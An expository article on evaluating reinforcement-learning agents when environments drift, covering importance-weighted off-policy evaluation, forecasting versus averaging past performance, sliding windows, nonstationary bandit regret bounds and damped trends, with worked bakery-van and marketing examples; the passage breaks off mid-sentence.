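# How evaluations that assume a fixed environment mislead when conditions drift

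## What an evaluation assumes when it treats the environment as fixed

Evaluating an AI agent means measuring how well it does a task that requires it to choose actions. Developers usually run the agent on simulated tasks, or use an earlier agent's records to estimate how the new one would have done, and report an average score. The score describes performance in a simulation or in the past, but most readers want to use it to predict the future, such as how many orders a new marketing system will bring in next month. That inference is sound as long as the test conditions persist. But customers, diseases, prices and machines all change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the agent and sometimes because of the agent's actions.

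The vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents use the rewards that follow their actions to learn how to act.

### One van and two roads

Suppose a bakery uses a program to route its delivery van. Each morning the program sends the van to market by the main road or a back street, and the bakery records whether the bread arrived on time. The *environment* is everything the program acts on: the roads, the traffic, the van, and the market's opening hour. Transition rules give the probability of each result of an action. A reward function assigns a value to each outcome, here 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. One morning's trip is an *episode*. The program's rule for choosing a route is its *policy*, usually written π. A policy can be random, such as taking the main road with probability 0.8 and the back street with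 probability 0.2. *Performance*, written $J_i(\pi)$, is the expected total reward of policy π in episode $i$. With these rewards, it is the probability of arriving on time on morning $i$.

An environment is *stationary* if its transition rules and reward function are the same in every episode, so $P_i = P$ and $R_i = R$ for all $i$. For any fixed policy $\pi$, $J_i(\pi)$ is then constant, and evaluators rely on this. Outcomes can still vary from morning to morning, with the van late on Tuesday and early on Wednesday, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

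The assumption is sometimes fine. The rules of checkers don't change, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) grant that a fixed program suffices for a game that researchers have already solved. Their paper, *Position*, argues for agents that keep learning after release. They think deployed agents elsewhere rarely face a stationary environment, and can just as rarely reset the world and try again. They support this with a few case studies rather than a survey of deployed systems, so "rarely" is their judgement, not a measured frequency.

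### Judging one policy from another's records

The bakery is now considering a new policy of taking the back street on 70 percent of mornings. It could try the policy and see how it performs. But when a bad policy would lose a lot of money or endanger patients, people prefer to estimate its performance beforehand from existing records. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. The policy in use when the data was collected is called the data-collecting policy, written β.

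The bakery has records of 100 mornings. The unweighted average, 66 on-time deliveries in 100, measures the old policy, which mostly used the main road. *Importance weighting* corrects for the difference between the policies by multiplying each outcome by how many times as likely the new policy is to take the logged action as the old one was.

| Road | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Trips | On time | On time × weight |
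|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 80 | 48 | 18 |
| Back street | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 20 | 18 | 63 |

The weighted total is 81, and dividing by 100 mornings gives an estimate of 0.81 for the new policy. The main road worked 60 percent of the time and the back street 90 percent, so a direct calculation gives the same result, 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81.

When an episode has many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. For one logged episode, with states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$, the estimate is

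$$\hat{J}_i(\pi) = \left(\prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\sum_{t} r_t .$$

The method works only if the data-collecting policy had a real chance of taking every action the new policy might take. If the old program had never used the back street, there would be no back-street outcomes to reweight. The estimates are also noisy because they can depend heavily on a few outcomes. Twenty back-street trips account for 63 of the 81 points above, and in an episode of ten decisions, each twice as likely under the new policy as under the old, a single logged outcome would carry a weight of 1,024.

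None of this yet requires a stationary environment. Each $\hat{J}_i(\pi)$ is correct on average for its own morning, whatever happened on other mornings. Stationarity comes in at the next step, which Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, describe as the standard approach. The evaluator averages the estimates from all past episodes,

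$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{J}_i(\pi),$$

and offers the result as the performance to expect in episode $n+1$. Importance weighting has corrected for the difference between two policies. It has done nothing about the difference between two mornings. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, give a helpful picture of the same step: conventional methods fit a horizontal line through the past estimates and extend it.

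Split the bakery's file in half and the trouble becomes visible. Say the main road was equally good throughout, with 24 punctual trips out of 40 in each half, while the back street went from 10 out of 10 in the first fifty mornings to 8 out of 10 in the last fifty. The estimate for the new policy is then 0.88 for the first half and 0.74 for the second. The overall figure of 0.81 is still a good summary of the hundred mornings. If the back street goes on getting worse at the same pace, the true figure for the next fifty is 0.60. (Ten trips are far too few to tell a drop like this from bad luck. Imagine the same proportions in a file a hundred times as long.)

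Even with the old policy, where all the weights equal one, the evaluator would still be averaging over past mornings that may no longer resemble the next morning.

### Change within an episode and change between episodes

Traffic also changes within a single morning, but this kind of change is harmless because the evaluator can include the time of day in the *state*, the description of the situation on which the transition rules operate. "At 8:15 the main road takes forty minutes" is then a rule that holds every morning. Thomas and colleagues likewise handle change within an episode by including the time step in the state.

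The date could formally be included along with the time of day, but the evaluator can learn only from the parts of the calendar that recur, such as weekdays and seasons. After a hundred mornings, the file holds a hundred observations of the road at 8:15 but none of the road on morning 101. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) recommends treating predictable differences, such as lower rewards at night than by day, as part of the context in which the agent decides. The remaining change in the environment between episodes, whether gradual or sudden, is *drift*.

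Statisticians use the word "stationary" in another sense. In time-series analysis, a process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same when the window of time shifts. Suppose the back street is equally likely to be open or blocked at the start, and stays as it is each night with probability 0.9. A statistician calls this series stationary because the probabilities for mornings 1 to 5, calculated in advance, equal those for mornings 101 to 105. The bakery still faces drift, because a street that was open all last week can close on Monday and stay closed, making last week's average misleading. Research on bandits, decision problems in which every episode consists of a single action, mostly uses "stationary" in a sense that excludes such drift. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), for example, calls a bandit stationary only if shuffling the order of its rewards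 leaves their probabilities unchanged. The street fails that test because, over four mornings, two open followed by two blocked is much more likely than a strict alternation.

### Who or what causes the drift

In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of research on agents that never stop learning, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) classify drift by what changes and what drives the change. The transition rules may change while the rewards stay the same, as when the council digs up a road. The rewards may also change on their own, as when the bakery decides that fuel matters more than punctuality.

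Their classification of drift by its cause matters more for evaluation. *Passive drift* would happen whatever the agent did, such as the back street icing over in winter. *Active drift* results from the agent's past actions. If the same program routes two hundred vans, it may send so many down the back street that the residents complain and the council puts in speed bumps. *Hybrid drift* combines the two, as when the street has both ice and new speed bumps. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that most experiments in their field deal with passive drift, although they consider hybrid drift the most representative of many real applications.

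The cause matters because the log records only the drift that happened under the policy that collected the data. If frost made the back street worse, it would have done so under the new policy too, and the log is a fair guide to the pace. If the bakery's own vans damaged the street, they did so under the old policy while using it on one morning in five, and the new policy would use it on seven mornings in ten. The logged decline is then a poor guide to future decline, and an analyst who mistakes active drift for passive drift will underestimate how much worse the street will get.

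### Correcting afterwards and forecasting

Thomas and colleagues call a method *reactive* if it corrects for a change only after the change has appeared in the data. The plain average reacts slowly. It falls as worse mornings accumulate, but it never catches up with a steady decline. An average over only recent mornings, or a policy that the bakery retrains every month, reacts faster because it discards old data. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) found in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* that performance still lags behind the environment when a method adapts to recent data in this way.

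A *predictive* method models how performance changes and estimates it for future episodes. Chandak and Theocharous's group first use importance weighting to estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode, then fit a curve to those estimates and extend it to the next episode. They don't have to model the roads or the traffic, because the performance estimates already reflect every change that matters to the policy. For the bakery, the simplest curve is a straight line through 0.88 and 0.74, which gives 0.60 for the next fifty mornings.

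Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens on the back street next. The numbers below are the errors of three forecasts (forecast minus truth) under three possible futures.

| Forecast for the new policy | Decline continues (truth 0.60) | Decline stops (truth 0.74) | Street recovers (truth 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all mornings: 0.81 | +0.21 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Average of the last fifty: 0.74 | +0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
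| Line through the two halves: 0.60 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

Each of the three forecasts is the best in one future. The straight line has the largest error in the table when the street recovers, because an analyst who extrapolates a temporary disturbance does worse than one who ignores it. Khetarpal and colleagues report that approaches to passive drift generally treat the pattern of change as too hard to learn and settle for a "purely reactive philosophy". Given the errors in the right-hand column, that choice may be reasonable.

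### Is a changing environment just a larger fixed one?

A theorist may object that drift appears only when the environment is defined too narrowly. Frost, potholes and the council's plans all follow laws of their own. If the state included them and everything else that varies, the result would be one larger environment whose rules never change.

This is mathematically correct. Khetarpal and colleagues show it for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. They replace each state $s$ with the pair $(s, t)$, where $t$ is the time, which the agent cannot observe. Transition rules that varied with time become fixed rules on pairs, so the drifting process becomes a stationary one with a hidden component.

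*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that, under the usual definition, the same problem can be both stationary and non-stationary, depending on how it is described. In the paper's example, one action pays off with probability 0.8. The other action's payoff probability is redrawn before every round and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who tracks these hidden draws sees a problem that keeps changing, while an observer who sees only payoffs sees a coin with fixed odds of one half. The choice of description doesn't affect a forecast, since the expected payoff is 0.5 either way, but it does affect the benchmark used to judge an agent. An imaginary competitor who knew the hidden draws would average 0.9 a round. No real agent can average more than 0.8, so even the best possible agent appears to fall short by 0.1 a round. The paper proposes a definition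 that avoids the hidden draws and classifies any two problems the same way if an agent could not tell them apart.

So the objection is right about the formalism, but accepting it doesn't improve the bakery's forecast. The standard estimator averages over repeated episodes, and the larger environment has only one episode, which is still running. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) consider this redescription in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* and explain why the usual tools fail on it. Evaluators can get repetition by resetting the environment and drawing a fresh run, which is possible in a simulator but not in a city or a health service. Otherwise they can wait for one long run to pass through the same states repeatedly, which works if the environment is *ergodic*, meaning roughly that no condition ever disappears permanently. Public health, their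 example, has a single long history, and nobody can revisit past years. The existing methods for one long run also require the evaluator to observe the true state, but the enlarged state consists largely of things nobody observed. In Behdin and colleagues' formalism, too, the environment responds to the entire history so far, and no history can occur twice.

The larger view is useful when conditions recur. If the back street is always in one of three conditions, and each has occurred many times, an analyst can estimate how each condition behaves and how often one changes to another. Khetarpal and colleagues add that an agent taking this view can become steadily surer of the overall pattern, whereas an agent that assumes only that change is slow can never look beyond the near future. But the claim that the street has three recurring conditions is a substantive one, and it doesn't follow from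 the larger view.

### Why every forecast needs an assumption

No method can learn everything from the record without such claims. For any method and any record of $n$ mornings, there are two possible worlds that both produce this record but differ on morning $n+1$, when the policy is certain to succeed in one and certain to fail in the other. The method receives the same record in both worlds, so it gives the same forecast. No number is closer than 0.5 to both 0 and 1, so in at least one world the forecast is off by 0.5 or more. Someone with no data could guarantee an error no larger than that by always answering 0.5. The argument works for every $n$, so a longer record doesn't help. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues make the same point about environments in general: if change can be arbitrary, future performance could lie anywhere between the extremes of the possible outcomes, whatever the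 data.

An evaluator therefore has to rule some futures out. Stationarity rules out nearly all of them, and researchers have several weaker restrictions to offer. One is that the environment stays constant between occasional jumps. Another is that the environment changes but the way it changes is fixed, an assumption known as higher-order stationarity. A third puts a limit on how fast the transition rules and rewards can move, and it sounds safer than it is. Chandak and Jordan's group calculated what such a limit implies for performance. Let γ be the discount factor, the number below 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the transition probabilities shift by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total from one episode to the next, and expected rewards shift by at most $\epsilon_R$, then performance shifts by at most

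$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R .$$

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, an unchanged reward function and a shift of 0.001 in the transition probabilities, the bound is 9.9, and the best possible total is 100. The paper constructs an environment in which the bound holds exactly, so a shift this small can change performance by almost a tenth of its maximum in a single episode. The paper therefore assumes that performance itself follows a smooth trend, and states that this excludes sudden breaks and any drift that the agent causes.

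Data can count against such assumptions. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues suggest testing whether the chosen type of curve fits past performance before trusting its forecast. A bad fit is a good reason not to rely on the forecast, but a good fit shows only that the assumption has held so far. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, expresses doubt that any single algorithm for continual learning will do well in all environments, and lists which environments suit which algorithm as an open problem. Chandak and Shankar's group describe an industrial motor that wears down for months with no effect on its output and then breaks. Its performance record is flat until the day it fails, so an average of the whole record, an average of its last few weeks and a fitted trend would all forecast another normal day.

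## Forecasting against averaging on three years of marketing data

Adobe sells software that chooses which promotion each visitor to a company's website sees. To find out how much drift such software faces, Thomas and colleagues, from Adobe and Carnegie Mellon University, used three years of records from one Adobe client's website. They treated each visit as an episode and the promotion shown as the action. Developers of these systems usually count clicks as the reward, but Thomas and colleagues counted orders, because a click that leads to no sale has no value in itself. Performance here therefore means expected orders per visit.

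The evaluated policy was the same one that had collected the data, so every importance weight equals one and reweighting can't have caused any movement in the series. Orders per visit still rose a great deal over the three years. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would separate two averages at least this far, gave a p-value below 0.005 for the first 500 days against the second 500. The test assumes independent observations, but sales on neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Even so, averaging the whole record to predict the next month's orders would have given too low a forecast.

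### Turning an evaluation into a forecast

Thomas and colleagues call their main idea obvious in retrospect. The performance estimates for past episodes, taken in order, form a time series, and statisticians have many tools for predicting the next value. So the algorithm fits a time-series model to the estimates, rather than averaging them, and reports the model's prediction for the next episode.

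They used an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model from a package for the statistics program R. An ARIMA model usually predicts the next change in a series from a weighted sum of recent changes and forecast errors, then adds that change to the latest value. Only some ARIMA models project a trend into the future. The model with one round of differencing, one error term and no constant gives the same forecasts as an average whose weights shrink steadily with age, so it differs from a plain average only in giving older data less weight.

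Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four data sets. One was a simulation of a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. To imitate wear, they reduced the car's acceleration a little each episode, for a total loss of about 31 percent after 20,000 episodes. The other three, DM1 to DM3, came from the websites of three large companies. At each point, they used both methods to predict the next value from only the earlier data, then compared the predictions with the estimate that followed. The table lists the root mean squared errors, which give large misses more weight than small ones.

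| Data | Drift | Average of the past | ARIMA forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | strong, by design | 68.2 | 17.2 |
| DM1 | large | 0.00681 | 0.00334 |
| DM2 | mild | 0.00029 | 0.000248 |
| DM3 | little | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that drift appears to be the main source of error in standard evaluations of marketing policies. The DM1 result fits that conclusion, since the forecast had 76 percent less squared error than the average. The reduction was 27 percent on DM2 and zero on DM3, so the figures don't establish the claim for two of the three companies. The paper also states that the forecast had lower errors on all three marketing sets, although DM3 was a tie to the precision given. That tie is the evidence that forecasting does little harm when there's little drift, but it is weak evidence because the DM3 plot covers only about 200 hours of click-through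 rates, which can't show how a forecast behaves over years.

### What the marketing errors measure

Nobody observed the true performance on the marketing data, so the errors are distances from later estimates, which are also noisy, as the paper acknowledges. Even a perfect forecaster would have scored above zero. If the noise in the later estimates is independent of all the data the two methods used, it adds the same amount to both squared errors. It then does not change the ranking, but it makes the ratio between the errors understate the forecast's advantage.

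The noise may not have been independent. The targets were moving averages of the estimates over a short interval, and successive moving averages usually overlap. A seven-day average, for example, shares six of its days with the next day's average. If nothing drifts and the daily estimates are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the long-run average predicts the next seven-day figure with a root-mean-square error of 0.38, while repeating the latest seven-day figure gives an error of 0.20. The second method looks almost twice as good, but only because the figure it repeats shares six days of noise with the one it predicts. The paper doesn't say how much the marketing averages overlapped. DM3 is some evidence against this explanation, since overlap should have produced the same advantage there, and the car results are unaffected if the blocks of 100 episodes were separate. But the size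 of the gain on DM1 remains uncertain.

Thomas and colleagues compared ARIMA only with an average of the entire past, not with an average of the last month. Some ARIMA models do nothing except discard old data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of doing that from the benefit of anticipating the next change.

The forecasts also covered only one step ahead, for a policy that was already at least partly in use. A new policy could cause active drift that the series doesn't contain. Thomas and colleagues include this possibility in their definition of a drifting environment, giving the example of a driving policy that wears out the brake pads by braking often. But their algorithm has no step that deals with it.

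### Why more data makes the average worse

A short calculation shows how far behind an average falls. Suppose performance declines by $b$ in every episode, so that $J_i = a - bi$. The average of episodes 1 to $n$ estimates performance at the midpoint of the record, $(n+1)/2$, but the evaluator wants it at $n+1$. The error is

$$b\left(n+1-\frac{n+1}{2}\right) = \frac{b(n+1)}{2}.$$

The error grows with $n$. Each new episode moves the target by $b$ and the average by only half as much.

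The car data provide a rough check of the formula. The car's measured performance fell from about −400 to about −650 over 200 blocks of episodes, or 1.25 per block. At that rate, the formula gives a root-mean-square error of about 73 over the whole run. Thomas and colleagues measured 68.2, so the lag accounts for practically all of the average's error on the car.

What makes this dangerous in practice is that the usual measure of uncertainty goes the other way. Let $b$ be 0.01 and let each episode's estimate have noise with standard deviation $s = 1$. After 50 episodes the lag is 0.26 and a conventional 95 percent confidence interval is about ±0.28. After 200 episodes the lag has reached 1.0 while the interval has narrowed to ±0.16. An evaluator who collects four times as much data becomes more confident in a figure that is four times as wrong. (From about 350 episodes on, the decline itself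 adds enough scatter to widen the interval again, but much too slowly to catch up with the error.)

### A shorter memory or a straight line

The simplest remedy is to average only the last $w$ episodes. The lag drops to $b(w+1)/2$, which no longer depends on the length of the record, and the noise contributes a variance of $s^2/w$. A longer window therefore reduces the noise but increases the lag. With the numbers above, a window of 27 episodes gives the smallest typical error, 0.24, compared with 1.0 for the average of all 200.

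A straight line fitted by least squares has no lag if the decline really is a straight line. But it has more noise. For a line through $w$ episodes, the variance of the prediction for the next one is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{w} + \frac{3(w+1)}{w(w-1)}\right) = \frac{s^2(4w+2)}{w(w-1)} \approx \frac{4s^2}{w}.$$

The first term in the bracket comes from uncertainty about the height of the line at its midpoint. The second, which makes up about three quarters of the total, comes from uncertainty about the slope, which the evaluator multiplies by the distance from the midpoint to the next episode. When the trend is truly linear, a longer record adds no bias, so the evaluator can use all 200 episodes, and the typical error is 0.14.

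The line therefore beats the best window here, but only with a long record of steady decline. Its error is 0.40 with 27 episodes, and it becomes more accurate than the window after about 73 episodes. If there is no drift, the line's error on 200 episodes is 0.14, while the plain average's is 0.07. An evaluator who fits a trend that isn't there doubles the error, and would need four times the data to get the same precision back.

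### Evidence for forgetting

Choosing the window of 27 above requires knowing $b$, which gives it an unfair advantage. In *When People Change their Mind*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) studied how well such methods do on recommendation data. They combined importance weighting with two kinds of moving average. A sliding window weights the last τ interactions equally and ignores the rest. Exponential decay keeps every interaction but multiplies its weight by a factor α, slightly below 1, for each step of age.

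Their analysis assumes only that a policy's performance can't move by more than $k$ from one interaction to the next. The direction can change at any time. Under that assumption the plain average can be wrong by up to $k(t-1)/2$ after $t$ interactions, and the sliding window by up to $k(\tau-1)/2$ however long the record becomes. (The derivation above has a plus sign in place of the minus because its target is the next episode. Jagerman and colleagues estimate current performance.)

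Jagerman and colleagues built an artificial user from real data on LastFM, a music site, and Delicious, a bookmark-sharing site. They sorted each site's real users into ten groups with similar social connections and gave the artificial user the tastes of each group in turn, over a million interactions. In one version the tastes changed gradually from one group's to the next, in another they switched at once, and in a third they stayed fixed. They evaluated ten candidate policies, each trained on one group. Because the environment was simulated, they could also run each candidate for 20,000 interactions at any moment to measure its true performance, which Thomas and colleagues could not do with their marketing data.

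The mean squared errors, in thousandths, were:

| Method | LastFM, gradual | LastFM, abrupt | LastFM, no drift | Delicious, gradual | Delicious, abrupt | Delicious, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.029 | 7.787 | 1.183 | 0.312 | 0.469 | 0.022 |
| Sliding window | 1.709 | 3.041 | 1.657 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| Exponential decay | 1.541 | 2.981 | 1.408 | 0.099 | 0.218 | 0.070 |

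Forgetting cut the squared error by a factor of about three to four under gradual change. It still roughly halved the error under abrupt change, which breaks the assumption behind the analysis. On DM1, the ARIMA forecast had about a quarter of the plain average's squared error. The data sets differ too much for a direct comparison, but forgetting can clearly achieve a reduction of that size without any forecasting.

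The last column for each site shows the error that forgetting causes when nothing changes. This error is modest on LastFM and roughly three times as large on Delicious, though still small in absolute terms.

These results somewhat overstate how well the windows would work in practice. Jagerman and colleagues chose τ and α by searching for the values with the lowest error, which requires knowing the true performance, and a company evaluating an untried policy doesn't know it. The best window also differed between the sites, at 10,000 interactions for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious. Jagerman and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that estimates the speed of change from the difference between two moving averages taken at different times, and uses it to set the length of the memory. It performed about as well as the fixed version, and better when nothing drifted, but it has its own settings,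 which they tuned in the same way. From a forecaster's point of view, it's odd that the adaptive version measures a slope but uses it only to decide how much weight to give old data.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing how much past data to average over. It compares the average over each candidate window with the averages over all the shorter ones. When two of them differ by more than noise can explain, the method treats the excess as a sign that the longer window includes data from different conditions. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of apparent bias and noise. The resulting error is guaranteed to be no worse than that of the best window, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, even when the speed of the drift is unknown.

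The adaptive method was tested on the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints and on 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai. The best of five fixed windows was 64 weeks for the preprints and four months for the apartments. On the preprints, the adaptive method had a squared error of 2.4 thousandths, compared with 1.7 for the best window and 6.7 for the worst. On the apartments, its error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 and 0.095. It therefore did better than the worst window on both datasets, but was noticeably less accurate than the best window on the preprints.

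Han and colleagues show that if performance moves by at most Δ per period, the best window is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$ and its error to $\Delta^{1/3}$. The calculation with $b = 0.01$ follows the same pattern. When drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long, but the error only halves. Han and colleagues also cite a proof that no method can improve on the order $\Delta^{1/3}$ under this assumption. The straight line's error can keep shrinking as the record grows because the line relies on a stronger assumption, that the trend continues. A limit on the size of each step allows the trend to reverse at any time, and the best possible guarantee has to cover that case. The line does better only where the trend holds. Han and colleagues list trends and seasons as information their method doesn't use.

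### Old data without old answers

A windowed average is a poor basis for a confidence interval, even when its error is acceptable. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) divided film ratings from the MovieLens site into 24 periods of 60 days and computed 95 percent confidence intervals for a recommendation policy's current performance. When the estimate included even one earlier period, the confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time.

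Their alternative uses old data to make a first guess and fresh data to correct it. They train a model on past periods to predict the reward of each action, and take the evaluated policy's predicted reward as the guess. They then measure the prediction errors on the fresh data alone, reweight them to fit the evaluated policy, and add the average error to the guess. If the old predictions are bad, the correction removes their bias but adds noise. A further step rescales the old predictions with a small regression on the fresh data, which introduces a slight bias that disappears as the fresh sample grows. Among the methods with the right coverage, this one gave the narrowest confidence intervals. It assumes that the evaluator knows when the environment changes and that rewards stay stable between changes.

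Liu and Chandak's group then fed each method's estimates into a forecasting model to predict performance in the next interval. Some windowed estimates that were accurate for the present produced poor forecasts. The group suggests that a forecasting model can average out noise in its inputs but can't remove bias from them. If this is right, the order of operations in Thomas and colleagues' algorithm matters, and an evaluator who wants a forecast should give the model the noisy per-episode estimates without smoothing them first.

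### When forgetting is the best that anyone can do

The theoretical case for reactive methods comes from research on bandits, in which an agent must choose well while learning. The agent is scored by its *regret*, the expected reward it loses compared with always taking the best action at each moment. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) asked how low regret can be when rewards may drift in any pattern, such as a slow slide, a few jumps or a wave, as long as the total change stays within a budget $V$. They calculate the total by taking the largest change in any action's expected reward from each round to the next and adding these changes up over $T$ rounds.

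With $K$ actions, the lowest regret that any policy can guarantee is of the order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The argument for the limit is simplest with $K$ fixed. An opponent divides the rounds into batches of length $m$ and, at the start of each batch, randomly picks one action to be slightly better than the rest. If the advantage is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, no agent can reliably find the better action before the batch ends, so the agent loses about $\sqrt{m}$ per batch, or $T/\sqrt{m}$ over all $T/m$ batches. Shorter batches increase the total loss, but every switch uses up about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the budget $V$, so $m$ can't be smaller than about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. At that batch length, the loss is about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Forecasting can't reduce this loss because each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so past data contain no information about the next batch.

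A policy that resets on a schedule achieves this order, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of actions. Besbes and colleagues take an existing algorithm that gradually favours actions with high past rewards but still tries the others occasionally, and they erase its accumulated data at fixed intervals. With two actions, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 3, their formula gives a reset about every 157 rounds. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting of old data all reach the best possible order, so the choice among them makes little difference at this level of analysis.

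Smooth drift lowers the best possible regret, but reaching the lower rate doesn't require forecasting. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards that follow a curve whose slope can't change suddenly. The best possible regret falls from the order of $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{3/5}$. Over a million rounds, that is a drop from 10,000 to about 4,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 if there were no drift. The policy that reaches the lower rate also just restarts periodically and makes no use of slopes. Because the limit applies to every policy, one that did extrapolate could improve only on constant and logarithmic factors.

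This is a strong argument, but it concerns a somewhat different problem from the marketing department's. Regret measures how well an agent picks actions, and an agent can pick the right promotion all year without anyone knowing how many orders to expect in December. The guarantees are also for the worst pattern of change within the budget. Besbes and colleagues tested their policy on rewards that rose and fell in a sine wave, and the measured regret grew at close to the predicted rate. A forecaster who recognized the wave could have done much better, but a guarantee that also has to hold against the random opponent can't reflect that.

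A steady decline also uses up the budget at a constant rate. If every round brings a change of $b$, then $V$ is about $bT$, and the formula gives a regret proportional to $T$. The agent keeps losing on the order of $(Kb)^{1/3}$ per round, however long it runs. The error of the best window has the same one-third power.

The restart schedule also depends on knowing $V$, just as the best window depends on knowing $b$. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studies rewards with little or no noise. An agent then needs few samples to measure an action, but it still has to go back to inferior actions in case one has improved, and how often this is worthwhile depends on how much change to expect. Zhang proves that no single policy can match, for every budget, what a policy given the budget could achieve. In the noiseless case, the regret of any policy that isn't given the budget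 must be larger in some environments by a factor that grows with the fourth root of $T/K$. How best to schedule these checks under low noise when the budget is unknown is still an open problem.

### How far ahead the evaluator has to look

All the comparisons so far concern the present or the next step, but a company deciding on a campaign needs to know about the next quarter. The table below gives typical errors for episodes 201 and 300, again with 200 past episodes and a decline of 0.01 per episode.

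| Method | Episode 201, decline continues | Episode 300, decline continues | Episode 300, decline stops after 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the last 27 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Straight line | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.03 |

For the next episode the window is a tolerable substitute for the line. A hundred episodes out, under a continuing decline, its error is more than four times as large. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*

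A 2025 paper raises the same objection to sliding windows and exponential decay, which it finds significantly biased when the target lies in the distant future. If the decline stops, the line loses its advantage. It predicts a further fall of 1.0 that doesn't happen, so its forecast is too low by as much as the average of the whole record is too high.

*7.2 Trend methods*, a section of a forecasting textbook, notes that methods which continue a trend indefinitely tend to overshoot, especially at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) modified a standard trend method so that the projected trend fades out, with each step into the future adding less than the one before by a constant factor. *Why the damped trend works* cites a review which concluded that this damped method is hard to beat when a forecaster applies a single method to every series.

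With a damping factor of 0.98, the forecast for episode 300 is 0.42 below the level at episode 200, compared with 1.0 below for the undamped line. Ignoring noise, the damped forecast is 0.58 too high if the decline continues and 0.42 too low if it stops. Whether 0.98 is a good choice depends on how often such declines last. A company can learn that only from its own earlier trends, and three years of daily data give it ten separate 100-day stretches to examine.

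## Choosing an August recommendation policy from July's data

Thomas and colleagues forecast the performance of a marketing policy that a company was already using. Choosing a new policy for next month is harder because the developer has to search among many candidates and forecast each one's performance. Shimizu, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, set up this problem with the KuaiRec data set, which contains logs from the Chinese video-sharing app Kuaishou from 5 July to 5 September 2020. They trained one policy with each of six methods, using the records up to 4 August, and scored the policies on the month that followed.

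An episode is a single recommendation. The policy receives a description of the user and picks one of 100 videos. The reward is the *watch ratio*, the time the user spent playing the video divided by the video's length, so playing a clip twice gives a ratio of 2. To save computing time, the 100 videos are a random sample of the 3,327 in the data.

Performance drifts in these logs. Shimizu and colleagues plotted the daily watch ratio of a policy that picks videos at random, and in both months it tended to be high on Sundays and low on Mondays. A developer working on 4 August could try to use two kinds of regularity. One is a trend, where a policy that would have done better in each successive week of July may keep improving. The other is recurrence, where Sundays in August may resemble Sundays in July.

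### Searching for the policy with the best forecast

Prognosticator, which Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for the policy whose forecast performance is highest. It forecasts a policy's performance as in the bakery example, by fitting a trend curve to the past estimates. The forecast depends on the policy's adjustable parameters, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each would affect the forecast, then shift each one in the direction that raises it. It repeats this many times, runs the resulting policy for a few episodes, adds the new records to the old ones and starts again.

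When the curve comes from least squares, the forecast for episode $k+1$ is a weighted sum of the past estimates,

$$\hat J_{k+1}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\hat J_i(\pi),$$

and the direction of improvement is the same weighted sum of the directions for the single episodes. The weights depend only on the type of curve and the number of episodes. For a straight line, with $m=(k+1)/2$ as the midpoint of the record,

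$$w_i=\frac1k+\frac{(k+1-m)(i-m)}{\sum_{j}(j-m)^2}.$$

With four episodes, $m$ is 2.5 and the sum in the denominator is 5, so the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose a developer is comparing these two policies:

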